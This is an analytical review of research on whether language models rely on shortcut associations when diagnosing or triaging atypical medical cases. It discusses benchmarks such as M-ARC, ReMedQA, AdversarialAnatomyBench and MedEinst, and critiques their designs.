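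Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, compared how four Chinese models diagnosed relapsing polychondritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a very common lung disease, using 28 published cases of each. Each model first read the patient's history and ranked three possible diagnoses. It then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis.

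| Model | COPD, first guess | COPD, final | Relapsing polychondritis, first guess | Relapsing polychondritis, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

The low first guesses for the rare disease may be reasonable. Suppose a history fits 90% of patients with relapsing polychondritis and only 10% of patients with COPD, but COPD is a thousand times as common. COPD is still over a hundred times as likely, so a careful doctor would put it first too.

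The final diagnoses are more informative, because by then the models had test results that could outweigh the base rate. DeepSeek and Doubao changed their answers in many cases and ended up mostly right. Kimi and Leftdoctor, a model made for health care, were still wrong in about three quarters of the cases.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors behind the 55 wrong final diagnoses in cases of relapsing polychondritis. In 21 of the 61 errors, the model ignored negative evidence, such as a test result that counted against its diagnosis. In 14, it overlooked a specific feature of the disease. They classed only 9 as frequency-based matching, in which a model recognised clues to the rare disease but chose a common one anyway. That category comes closest to a shortcut association, though a model that keeps its first diagnosis after a negative test may also be taking a shortcut. COPD is more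 common than relapsing polychondritis among patients and presumably in text, so the comparison can't show which frequency influenced the models.

These results also don't show how the models would handle atypical COPD, because Wang and colleagues chose cases with clear diagnoses and excluded patients with other significant illnesses that might complicate the diagnosis.

### Textbook emergencies and less obvious ones

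A chatbot's advice on whether to go to hospital may matter more to the public than its diagnosis. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives such advice, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 vignettes. Clinicians wrote these for the study, so they are realistic but not real cases. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. Each vignette came in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

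In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of 128 responses gave advice that was not urgent enough. In the main test, 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) advised waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Those emergencies covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

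The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described the slightly raised carbon dioxide in his blood as an early sign that he was not getting enough air in and out. It then discounted the finding, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Ramaswamy as saying that the tool did well in textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

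Both patients have typical symptoms, such as wheezing in asthma. They differ in how far the name of the disease settles the advice. A suspected stroke is always an emergency, so a simple link between "stroke" and "emergency department" always gives the right advice. Most asthma attacks are not emergencies, so a link between "asthma attack" and "see a doctor soon" gives the wrong advice when details such as rising carbon dioxide show that the patient is getting worse. This explanation fits the asthma errors well but fits the ketoacidosis errors less well, because ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. ChatGPT Health sent all the ketoacidosis patients to the emergency department when given only their symptoms. When the vignette also included laboratory results, it failed to do so in 5 of 16 responses, and some explanations described the normal results as reassuring.

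Another explanation is that ChatGPT Health tends to choose the middle of the urgency scale. Its advice was too urgent in 65% of responses to minor complaints. But this tendency can't be the full explanation, because the tool always chose the most urgent option for textbook emergencies. In borderline cases, reassuring remarks from family or friends also influenced the advice, which changed in 13% of responses with such remarks and 3% without them.

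The figure of 52% depends heavily on the test's design. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original vignettes to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the emergencies in 8 of 48 responses (17%), all for the asthma patient without test results. When the messages were written in a patient's own style and the models answered in free text, the rate rose to 50%. However, all the under-triaged answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours".

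The answer format can also have the opposite effect, because a single letter or a four-point scale can hide what a model would tell a patient. On a newly written asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used one version of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had made one error in four on those same versions, so the 17% figure is not evidence that these models were three times as safe. But both these models and ChatGPT Health had trouble with the asthma case without test results, which looks like a real weak spot.

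A newer test suggests that the problem remains. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, covers questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses per model, the advice was not urgent enough in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so these rates can't show how much models improved during the year.

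### Unusual anatomy in medical images

Images allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can ask the same simple question about a typical and an atypical body. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdversarialAnatomyBench, which contains 100 images of rare anatomical variants and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on, need little medical knowledge.

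On average, 25 models that accept images as well as text got 71% of the typical images right and 28% of the atypical ones. GPT-5 scored 80% and 44%. Three medical students averaged 91% and 83%, so the atypical images were only slightly harder for them. The models' wrong answers were mostly ones that would be right for normal anatomy. For hands or feet with extra digits, they answered "five" 74% of the time, and for two kidneys fused into one, they answered "two" 96% of the time.

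Warning the models that an image might show rare anatomy helped a little, raising accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 percentage points for seven of eight models but lowering it by 6 points for the other. Giving three leading models a larger reasoning budget made almost no difference, and their results on atypical images varied by only 1 to 4 points.

Mayer and colleagues then told the models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, named an atypical answer, and asked for a different answer only if there was direct visual evidence for it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images and fell from 80% to 42% on typical ones. The rise is unsurprising because the prompt contained the right answer for those images. The fall is more informative because it shows that GPT-5 often accepted a false statement about an ordinary image that it could usually read correctly.

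An expectation from training or from the prompt can override what an image shows. But these models may also perceive images poorly, and if a model can't tell how many fingers a hand has, "five" is a sensible guess. Mayer and colleagues could not fully separate these two causes of error. Only the first would apply to written vignettes, which state the findings in words.

Models can also switch from their usual default to a different one. When the researchers turned 70 of the images into questions about treatment or follow-up, GPT-5 got 89% right for atypical anatomy but only 23% for typical anatomy. The models seemed to favour the more cautious option, which was correct for the patients with atypical anatomy.

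### Puzzle cases and MAI-DxO

The results so far are hard to reconcile with AI's success on some of the most difficult published cases. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials (Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026)).

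An earlier version had done about as well, scoring up to 85% on the same journal's cases (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*). The comparison with doctors was less fair then, because the 21 physicians, who scored 19.9%, had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). Even in the newer test, generalists faced cases they would often refer to a specialist.

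In MAI-DxO, one underlying model plays five doctors with different jobs. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another chooses tests. A third, the challenger, looks for evidence against the current favourite to stop the group from settling on a diagnosis too early. The remaining two watch costs and check the work. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, sometimes held on to a mistaken first impression when working alone.

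凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, retells one example from the study. A patient had suffered months of falls and leg weakness, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and tooth loss to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and low-fruit diet. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

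This looks like the Einstellung effect and a way around it, because the same kind of model found the answer once part of the system was assigned to challenge the first idea. But one case can't show that the challenger made the difference, since the other roles also changed how the model worked. Bleeding gums, lost teeth and a lack of fruit are also textbook features of scurvy, so once MAI-DxO took them into account, a strong association would have been enough to reach the diagnosis.

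Medical students learn to suspect common diseases before rare ones. The Stack raises the possibility that Microsoft's test measures the ability to diagnose rare diseases but not common ones. Journals tend to publish cases with surprising or instructive diagnoses, so a system that leans towards unusual diseases will gain marks on this test and lose few. In an ordinary clinic, the same habit would lead to unnecessary tests and worry. Recognising a painless heart attack, by contrast, means keeping a common disease in mind when its best-known symptom is absent.

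A published puzzle also has a known solution, and its author has usually included the findings that lead to it. Neither is guaranteed with a real patient. Microsoft's test removes some of this help by making the system request findings instead of reading them all at once. The style of a difficult case may also hint that the obvious answer is wrong, much as Mayer and colleagues' prompt told models to expect something unusual. This is conjecture, but it would help explain how models can do well on famous puzzles and still give routine answers elsewhere.

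Microsoft has partly answered the zebra objection by testing MAI-DxO on a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, where it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians. This makes it unlikely that the system succeeds only by guessing rare diseases, but a high overall score can still hide failures on the atypical minority. Both sets of cases were simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study did not measure patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

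### Atypical cases in standard evaluations

Evaluators could learn more about how well models handle atypical presentations by testing them routinely, but they generally don't. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, state that current evaluations do not specifically include such cases. Symptom checkers are apps and websites that suggest possible diagnoses and how urgently to seek care, and the paper also covers language models used for this purpose. One obstacle is that physicians have to agree on the right advice for each vignette, and the right advice is hard to determine when a patient's symptoms don't point to the disease she turns out to have.

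Kopka and Feufel propose a standard method that draws vignettes from real patients in proportion to the problems people bring to symptom checkers. They suggest at least 45 vignettes, so a representative set might contain only a few atypical ones. The method then removes any vignette on which the checkers with high overall scores do no better than the rest. This is a sensible way to find badly written cases, but it could also remove good atypical ones. If the best checkers score well because of strong associations, they would lose their advantage on atypical cases. The method makes an exception for a plausible case that no checker solves, which evaluators may keep if physicians can solve it. To study atypical presentations, evaluators would need to sample such cases deliberately and extend the exception to cases that only the weaker checkers solve.

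## What do altered exam questions reveal?

Researchers can alter exam questions that models already answer well instead of collecting new atypical cases. Models have little room left to raise their scores on the original questions. Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard no longer adds new models because scores have stopped rising. In April 2026, its top three models scored within 0.15 percentage points of each other. The top model, OpenAI's o1, scored 96.5% and dates from 2024.

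In a typical case, a model can get the right answer either by using a shortcut or by carefully weighing the findings. To tell which method it used, researchers need questions on which the two methods give different answers. One way to create these is to alter existing questions.

An alteration can also make a question harder for reasons largely unrelated to medicine, such as an unfamiliar format. A lower score is evidence of a shortcut association mainly when the alteration changes the facts about the patient so that the usual association leads to a wrong answer.

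### A patient without a brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (M-ARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions meant to provoke the Einstellung effect. Some questions combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual response. Others give a measurement near the usual cut-off for treatment, but the cut-off doesn't apply to the patient. In 53 questions, one option is to seek more information. The set includes only questions that at least two of three physicians on a panel thought reasonable for a new medical graduate.

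One question, which Kim and colleagues print in full, concerns a lethargic 40-year-old with the invented "Nobrain syndrome". The patient has no brain, eyes or limbs, is on life support, and takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. An electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lacks a rhythm that healthy people have. The options are:

- a CT scan to look for bleeding inside the skull
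- an MRI scan to look for a stroke
- another EEG
- more history
- plasma and vitamin K, which reverse the effect of warfarin

GPT-4o chose the plasma and vitamin K. Its explanation was that the drugs, the lethargy and the abnormal EEG suggested bleeding inside the skull. This patient has no brain that could bleed or have a stroke, although the worry would be reasonable in an ordinary patient. The abnormal EEG is what one would expect without a brain, so the scans and a second EEG are pointless. Nothing else in the case points to bleeding, so there is no reason to reverse the warfarin. The remaining option is to ask for more history, such as how long the patient has been lethargic.

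Five physicians averaged 66% on M-ARC. In the first version of the study, the best models of late 2024 were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 50%, and o1, with 48%. The published version added DeepSeek's R1, with 52%, and V3, with 50%. So o1, which topped the MedQA leaderboard, got fewer than half of these questions right, although they require only basic clinical knowledge.

The cases are contrived, and Kim and colleagues agree that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients. They say they wanted to find weaknesses, not to predict performance in a clinic. Such odd cases also make wrong answers harder to interpret. A person with no brain can't be lethargic in the usual sense, so a model might treat the premise as a mistake and answer the nearest sensible question. GPT-4o's explanation never mentions the missing brain, so the model could have done this or taken a shortcut from warfarin to bleeding.

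Another question is unusual only in its setting. A man who has lived all his life on a space station, where his blood pressure is normally about 90/60, appears to be asleep. His pulse is 40 and his blood pressure is 75/59. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the right answer is to try to wake him. A doctor on Earth could face a similar choice, so this error is better evidence of a shortcut from low blood pressure to a drug that raises it.

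The physicians' errors raise the possibility that some questions are faulty. On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong, and on three of those, at least four were. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, about the same as on the whole set. Over 15 attempts at each question, it was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. That holds for ambiguous questions, but a question with the wrong answer marked as correct would make a good model look consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues also inspected the eight questions that both R1 and most physicians missed and found no systematic flaw. Excluding those eight would raise R1's score to no more than about 57%. The physicians had only two hours for all 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, so some of their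 errors were probably slips.

A more serious weakness of M-ARC is that its questions have no unaltered versions, so nobody can check whether GPT-4o would have chosen correctly for a similar patient who had a brain. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet confirmed that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. Strong models of 2024 failed on many questions that most doctors answered correctly, but the results don't show how many of those failures came from associations.

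Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a large set of medical benchmarks. The models averaged 36.8% on M-ARC and 78.4% on MedQA. Many of the models are small, so these averages are a poor guide to how the best ones perform. M-ARC scores also depend partly on the order of the answer options. Grok 4's scores differed by 11 percentage points between runs with shuffled options, but by only 2 points when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the differences were 5 and 3 points.

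### None of the other answers

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", without changing the patient descriptions. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in percentage points |
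|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's prose assigns three of these drops to different models. The figures here follow its table, as does the news report by The Decoder, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.)

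DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The Decoder points out that the study left out newer reasoning models, such as GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might have done better.

The altered questions do not require quite the same reasoning as the originals, although Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is unchanged and that a model which reasons should therefore keep its score. A model can answer an original question by finding the best option, but to answer the altered version it has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, not just second best. In the paper's example, where the original answer was "Reassurance", a model has to judge whether an extra test would be a mistake or merely unnecessary. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions,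 presumably because another option became defensible once the best one was gone, which suggests that this judgment is often difficult. No doctors answered both versions, so the models' drop in score can't be compared with a human one.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this objection in *ReMedQA*. They gave 11 models seven versions of each question, including one with the same substitution and one without any options. For models of all sizes, the substitution reduced accuracy more than any other change. It also led models to depart most often from the answers they had given without options. When a model gives the right treatment without options but picks a wrong one from a list, the error comes from how it handles the list rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. The drops that Bedi and colleagues found are therefore real, but the models probably depend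 on clinical associations less than those drops suggest.

### Missing images and shuffled options

Some exam questions come with an X-ray, a photograph of a rash or another image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*.

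A model can score well without the images for legitimate reasons. If the text describes a cough and fever, a doctor might also guess pneumonia without seeing the X-ray. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text alone. Without the images, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o answered only 3.4% correctly, mainly because it often declined to answer, which is the more sensible response.

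To find out where the extra correct answers came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions. With all four replaced and no image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly 20%, so the original wrong options must have helped it. With the image, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. The original options could have helped in two ways, neither of which involves a link between a symptom and a disease. Examiners choose wrong options that resemble the right one, which may make the right one easier to guess. The model may also have seen these published questions during training and recognised the set of options.

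Shuffling the options had a smaller effect. Without images, GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 10 of the 175 questions, while o4-mini's score did not change. With images, GPT-5's score rose by 4.6 points, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

The study's most relevant test for clinical associations used 40 questions whose answers depended closely on the image. Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that fitted a different option but kept the text and options the same, so the correct answer changed, as it would for a patient with a different finding.

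| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Some of the drop may have other causes. The new images may be harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and the model may have memorized the original question and its answer. GPT-5 was still right about half the time with the new images, so it was often using them.

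### Irrelevant details and new wordings

Another approach is to add or change something that should make no difference. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier examples in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*. In one, called MedFuzz, researchers led models to wrong answers by breaking assumptions built into the wording of exam questions. In the other, which Bitterman also describes, performance fell by up to 10% when researchers swapped brand and generic drug names.

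Such a test measures different things depending on which detail is added or changed. Suppose someone adds to a heart attack vignette that the patient's brother has asthma. If the model then diagnoses asthma, it has given more weight to the link between breathlessness and asthma than to the patient's own findings. This is a realistic clinical error, since patients mention many things that turn out not to matter. Replacing a drug's name with another name for the same drug tests whether the model connects the two. A failure here matters for safety, but it does not necessarily mean that the model favours a typical presentation.

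*ReMedQA* tests changes of form more systematically. Its seven versions of a question are:

- the original
- one with the correct option always in position D
- one without the letters A to D
- one with Roman numerals instead of letters
- one that asks for the three wrong options
- one with the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options"
- one with no options at all

Cocchieri and colleagues then counted how often a model was right on all seven. The questions came from MedQA and two other collections.

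| Model | Average accuracy across versions | Right on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% |

The figures in the second column look alarming partly because a model must answer all seven versions of a question correctly to get credit. If GPT-5-mini had an 84.4% chance of answering each version correctly, independent of the others, it would get all seven right only 0.844⁷ of the time, or about 31%. If it missed the same questions in every version, the figure would be 84.4%. The actual figure of 58% is about halfway between, so its errors depend partly on the question and partly on the version.

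Some of the inconsistency may also be random, because each model answered each version only once. When a model changed its answer on just one version, that version usually included "none of the provided options", asked for the wrong options, or gave no options. These versions give the model a different task. Replacing A to D with Roman numerals is closer to a pure change of form, and it was seldom the only version that changed a model's answer.

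### Answers without a question

Multiple-choice options can help a model answer correctly even when it has no information about the patient. Cocchieri and colleagues gave three of the best models the options without the question. The models typically chose correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had no clinical findings to associate with a disease, so they must have used cues in the options or recalled the original questions.

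Griot and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, so that no model could have learned about it in training. A physician wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote exam questions from it. Together they produced 488 questions with four options each. The models being tested received the questions but not the textbooks.

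Language models averaged 64% on English and French exam questions about an invented organ. Two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions scored 27% each, about what guessing would give. They said they had to guess because many questions required them to recall invented facts. The models had no real knowledge of the organ either, so their advantage must have come from the way the questions and options were written. Griot and colleagues found that a model often relied on superficial cues and test-taking strategies, and made up reasons for its choice.

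The 64% probably overstates how much such cues help in a real exam. Language models wrote these questions and may have phrased right and wrong answers differently in ways other models can detect. Professional examiners try to avoid such giveaways. The 40% to 50% from options alone is a better guide for real exams, although some of those correct answers may come from remembering published questions.

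Asking for free answers removes these cues. In *ReMedQA*, large models generally did better with options than without them, while small models often did worse. Multiple choice can therefore overstate a large model's ability and understate a small one's. A free answer can still come from a shortcut association, since "heart attack" may suggest "chest pain" even when no options are listed.

### New questions for recent models

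If models relied mainly on remembering published questions, they should do much worse on new ones. Two recent tests point in different directions.

In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models from late 2025 write 300 difficult exam questions. A search of MedQA and other public collections found no close matches. The same six models then scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the full set. Physicians scored 85.6% on a subset of 90, so the questions weren't trivial. Memory of particular questions therefore can't explain most of these models' performance.

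The result is much weaker evidence about shortcut associations. A model that relies on the link between heart attacks and chest pain can still correctly answer a new question about a typical heart attack. The way questions were selected may also have favoured the models, because a question counted only if at least four of the six models judged it valid. If most of them shared a misleading association, they might have rejected a good question because they judged its correct answer to be wrong.

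Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, reports larger differences for models from 2026. It wrote 200 new questions with images in the style of an existing public test, MedXpertQA. Scores fell from 79.5% on the public test to 64.7% on the new one for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 79.8% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5, and from 83.5% to 62.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models may have learned some of the public questions, but the new ones may also be harder. Doctors' scores on both sets would help decide between these explanations.

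### Clinical associations or exam technique

The alterations differ in what they change, and that determines what a wrong answer can mean.

| Alteration | What changes | What a failure may show |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that rules out the familiar answer (M-ARC) | The patient | A shortcut association, or confusion about a strange case |
| A different image with the same text | The patient | A shortcut association, poor reading of images, or memory of the question |
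| An irrelevant detail | The description of the patient | A shortcut association, if the detail suggests another disease |
| "None of the other answers" | The options | Mostly poor exam technique |
| Shuffled or relabelled options | The options | Poor exam technique |

Removing the question or image, or inventing an organ, works the other way round, because there it is success that reveals exam technique.

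Only the first three alterations can provide direct evidence about clinical associations, and their best-documented examples have weaknesses. M-ARC has no ordinary versions of its questions for comparison, and the swapped images also test visual perception. A pair of plausible written cases that differ in one decisive finding would avoid both problems.

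## Do models change the diagnosis when one decisive finding changes?

A counterfactual pair is two nearly identical vignettes in which a small change makes a different diagnosis correct. For example, both might describe a man with sudden chest pain, but in one he has previously had a collapsed lung and in the other a blood clot in a deep vein. Researchers give a model each vignette separately and compare the two diagnoses.

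The original case helps rule out causes of error other than a shortcut, such as a confusing format. A model that solves it can evidently handle a vignette of that length and style, and the changed case uses almost the same words. If the model repeats its original diagnosis for the changed case, it has answered as if the decisive finding had not changed, which is what a shortcut association would produce.

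A model that gets the original case right and the changed case wrong may not be relying on a shortcut. It may be worse at diagnosing the second disease in general, or the findings in the changed case may point less clearly to one diagnosis. Doctors' scores on the same pairs would show whether the changed cases are harder.

### From pneumothorax to pulmonary embolism

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 counterfactual pairs from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated patients. DDXPlus lists each patient's symptoms, medical history and possible diagnoses, with a probability for each diagnosis. The pairs cover 49 diseases, most of them common in emergency medicine.

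One of the patients is a 22-year-old man with sudden, stabbing pain on the right side of his chest. The pain gets worse when he breathes in deeply. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low. He smokes, a member of his family has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and he has had a spontaneous one himself. The diagnosis is another spontaneous pneumothorax. Chen and colleagues turned patients like him into pairs in four steps:

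1. They kept only patients for whom DDXPlus gave the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor almost the same probability, within half a percentage point. For this man, the competitor was pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs.
2. A language model turned the patient's record into a first-person account.
3. A model picked out the one phrase that most favoured pneumothorax over embolism, "I have had a spontaneous pneumothorax". It replaced this with a finding from the DDXPlus list for embolism, a past deep vein thrombosis. Such a clot, usually in a leg, can break loose and travel to the lungs. The rest of the account stayed the same.
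4. Three models judged the result. The pair entered the benchmark if at least two of them agreed that the changed account supported the new diagnosis.

The correct answer to the changed case is pulmonary embolism, but the model in the published example still answered spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Apart from the man's own history, everything that had pointed to that diagnosis, including the family history, was still in the text.

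### Baseline accuracy, robust accuracy and the trap rate

Chen and colleagues report three scores. Out of N pairs, the model solves the original case in A pairs and both cases in B pairs. In C pairs, it solves the original case and then gives the same diagnosis for the changed one.

Baseline accuracy = A / N

Robust accuracy = B / N

Bias trap rate = C / A

The first two scores are shares of all pairs, but the trap rate is a share of the pairs whose original case the model solved. For GPT-5, the scores are 54.30%, 15.78% and 51.87%. Converted into approximate numbers of pairs, they look like this:

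| GPT-5's answers | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of solved originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case wrong | 2,460 | 45.7% | – |
| Both cases right | 849 | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Original right, same diagnosis repeated | 1,516 | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Original right, some other wrong answer | 558 | 10.4% | 19.1% |

In 2,074 instances, GPT-5 solved the original case but failed the changed one. In 558 of these failures (27%), it gave a third diagnosis that was correct for neither case, which for the man with chest pain might be pneumonia. These errors are not examples of the Einstellung effect, because the model abandoned its earlier answer. Such errors made up 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures.

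If the trap rate counted every wrong answer to a changed case, GPT-5's would be about 71%. The last column of the next table shows the rate under this wider rule for several models.

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Trap rate | Any wrong second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 12.5% | 47.1% | 74% |
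| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 71% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are trapped more often, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do combine the highest baseline accuracy with high trap rates. Across the 15 models tested on their own, however, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate is only about 0.5, and it falls to about 0.3 without the two weakest models. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models have learned the usual patterns so well that they overlook evidence against those patterns.

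The claim also depends on which failures count. By the wider rule, GPT-5 failed about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, and it solved both cases more often than any other model tested on its own. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table mainly because its wrong answers were more varied. When the stronger models failed the changed cases, they were more likely to repeat the original diagnosis, but as a group they did not fail those cases more often.

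### Missed, noticed or explained away

Chen and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to see what happened to the decisive finding. They sorted the failures into three types:

- Blindness: the model never mentions the finding. For the man with chest pain, it would not mention the deep vein thrombosis at all.
- Underthinking: the model mentions the finding but settles on the likeliest-looking diagnosis without testing it against the alternative.
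- Overthinking: the model discusses the finding and then invents a reason why it fits the original diagnosis after all.

For GPT-5, the shares were just over 35%, 43% and 22%. In most of its failures, GPT-5 noted the decisive finding but gave it too little weight. GPT-5 itself sorted the failures, although human experts checked a subset and mostly agreed with it. The sorting also depends on what a model writes down. A model that never mentions the thrombosis may have overlooked it, or may have considered it but left it out of its explanation.

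### Is the second diagnosis really the better one?

A baseline accuracy of 54% is surprisingly low for a leading model diagnosing common diseases from what Chen and colleagues describe as typical presentations. The filter in the first step probably explains much of the low score. If two diagnoses are almost equally probable given everything in the vignette, even a perfect reasoner will pick the right one only about half the time. A model may solve such a case partly by luck, so the original case is a weaker check on its competence than the design implies.

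The same filter should make the changed cases easier. The DDXPlus probabilities made pneumothorax and embolism equally likely in the original case, where the man's previous pneumothorax counted in favour of a new one. Without that history, embolism should be more likely, and the thrombosis should make it more likely still. But this argument depends on those probabilities being realistic. Many doctors would probably have considered pneumothorax much more likely in the original case, because the man was a young smoker with a previous pneumothorax and an affected relative.

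How strongly the unchanged findings favour pneumothorax then decides which answer to the changed case is right. Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose that these findings make pneumothorax five times as likely as embolism, and that a past deep vein thrombosis is ten times as common in patients with embolism as in patients with pneumothorax. Embolism is then twice as likely as pneumothorax, and a model that repeats its first diagnosis is wrong. If the unchanged findings favour pneumothorax by twenty to one, pneumothorax is still twice as likely as embolism, and the "trapped" model has given the better answer. (A doctor would order imaging in either case.)

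The model judges were given the new diagnosis and asked whether the changed vignette had enough evidence to make it "a plausible and likely diagnosis". Both pneumothorax and embolism could pass that test for the same patient, so passing it doesn't show which is more likely. The judges were GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were also among the models tested. This probably didn't lower their scores, since pairs that two of them found unconvincing never entered the benchmark, but it means the judges may miss the same things as the models they helped test.

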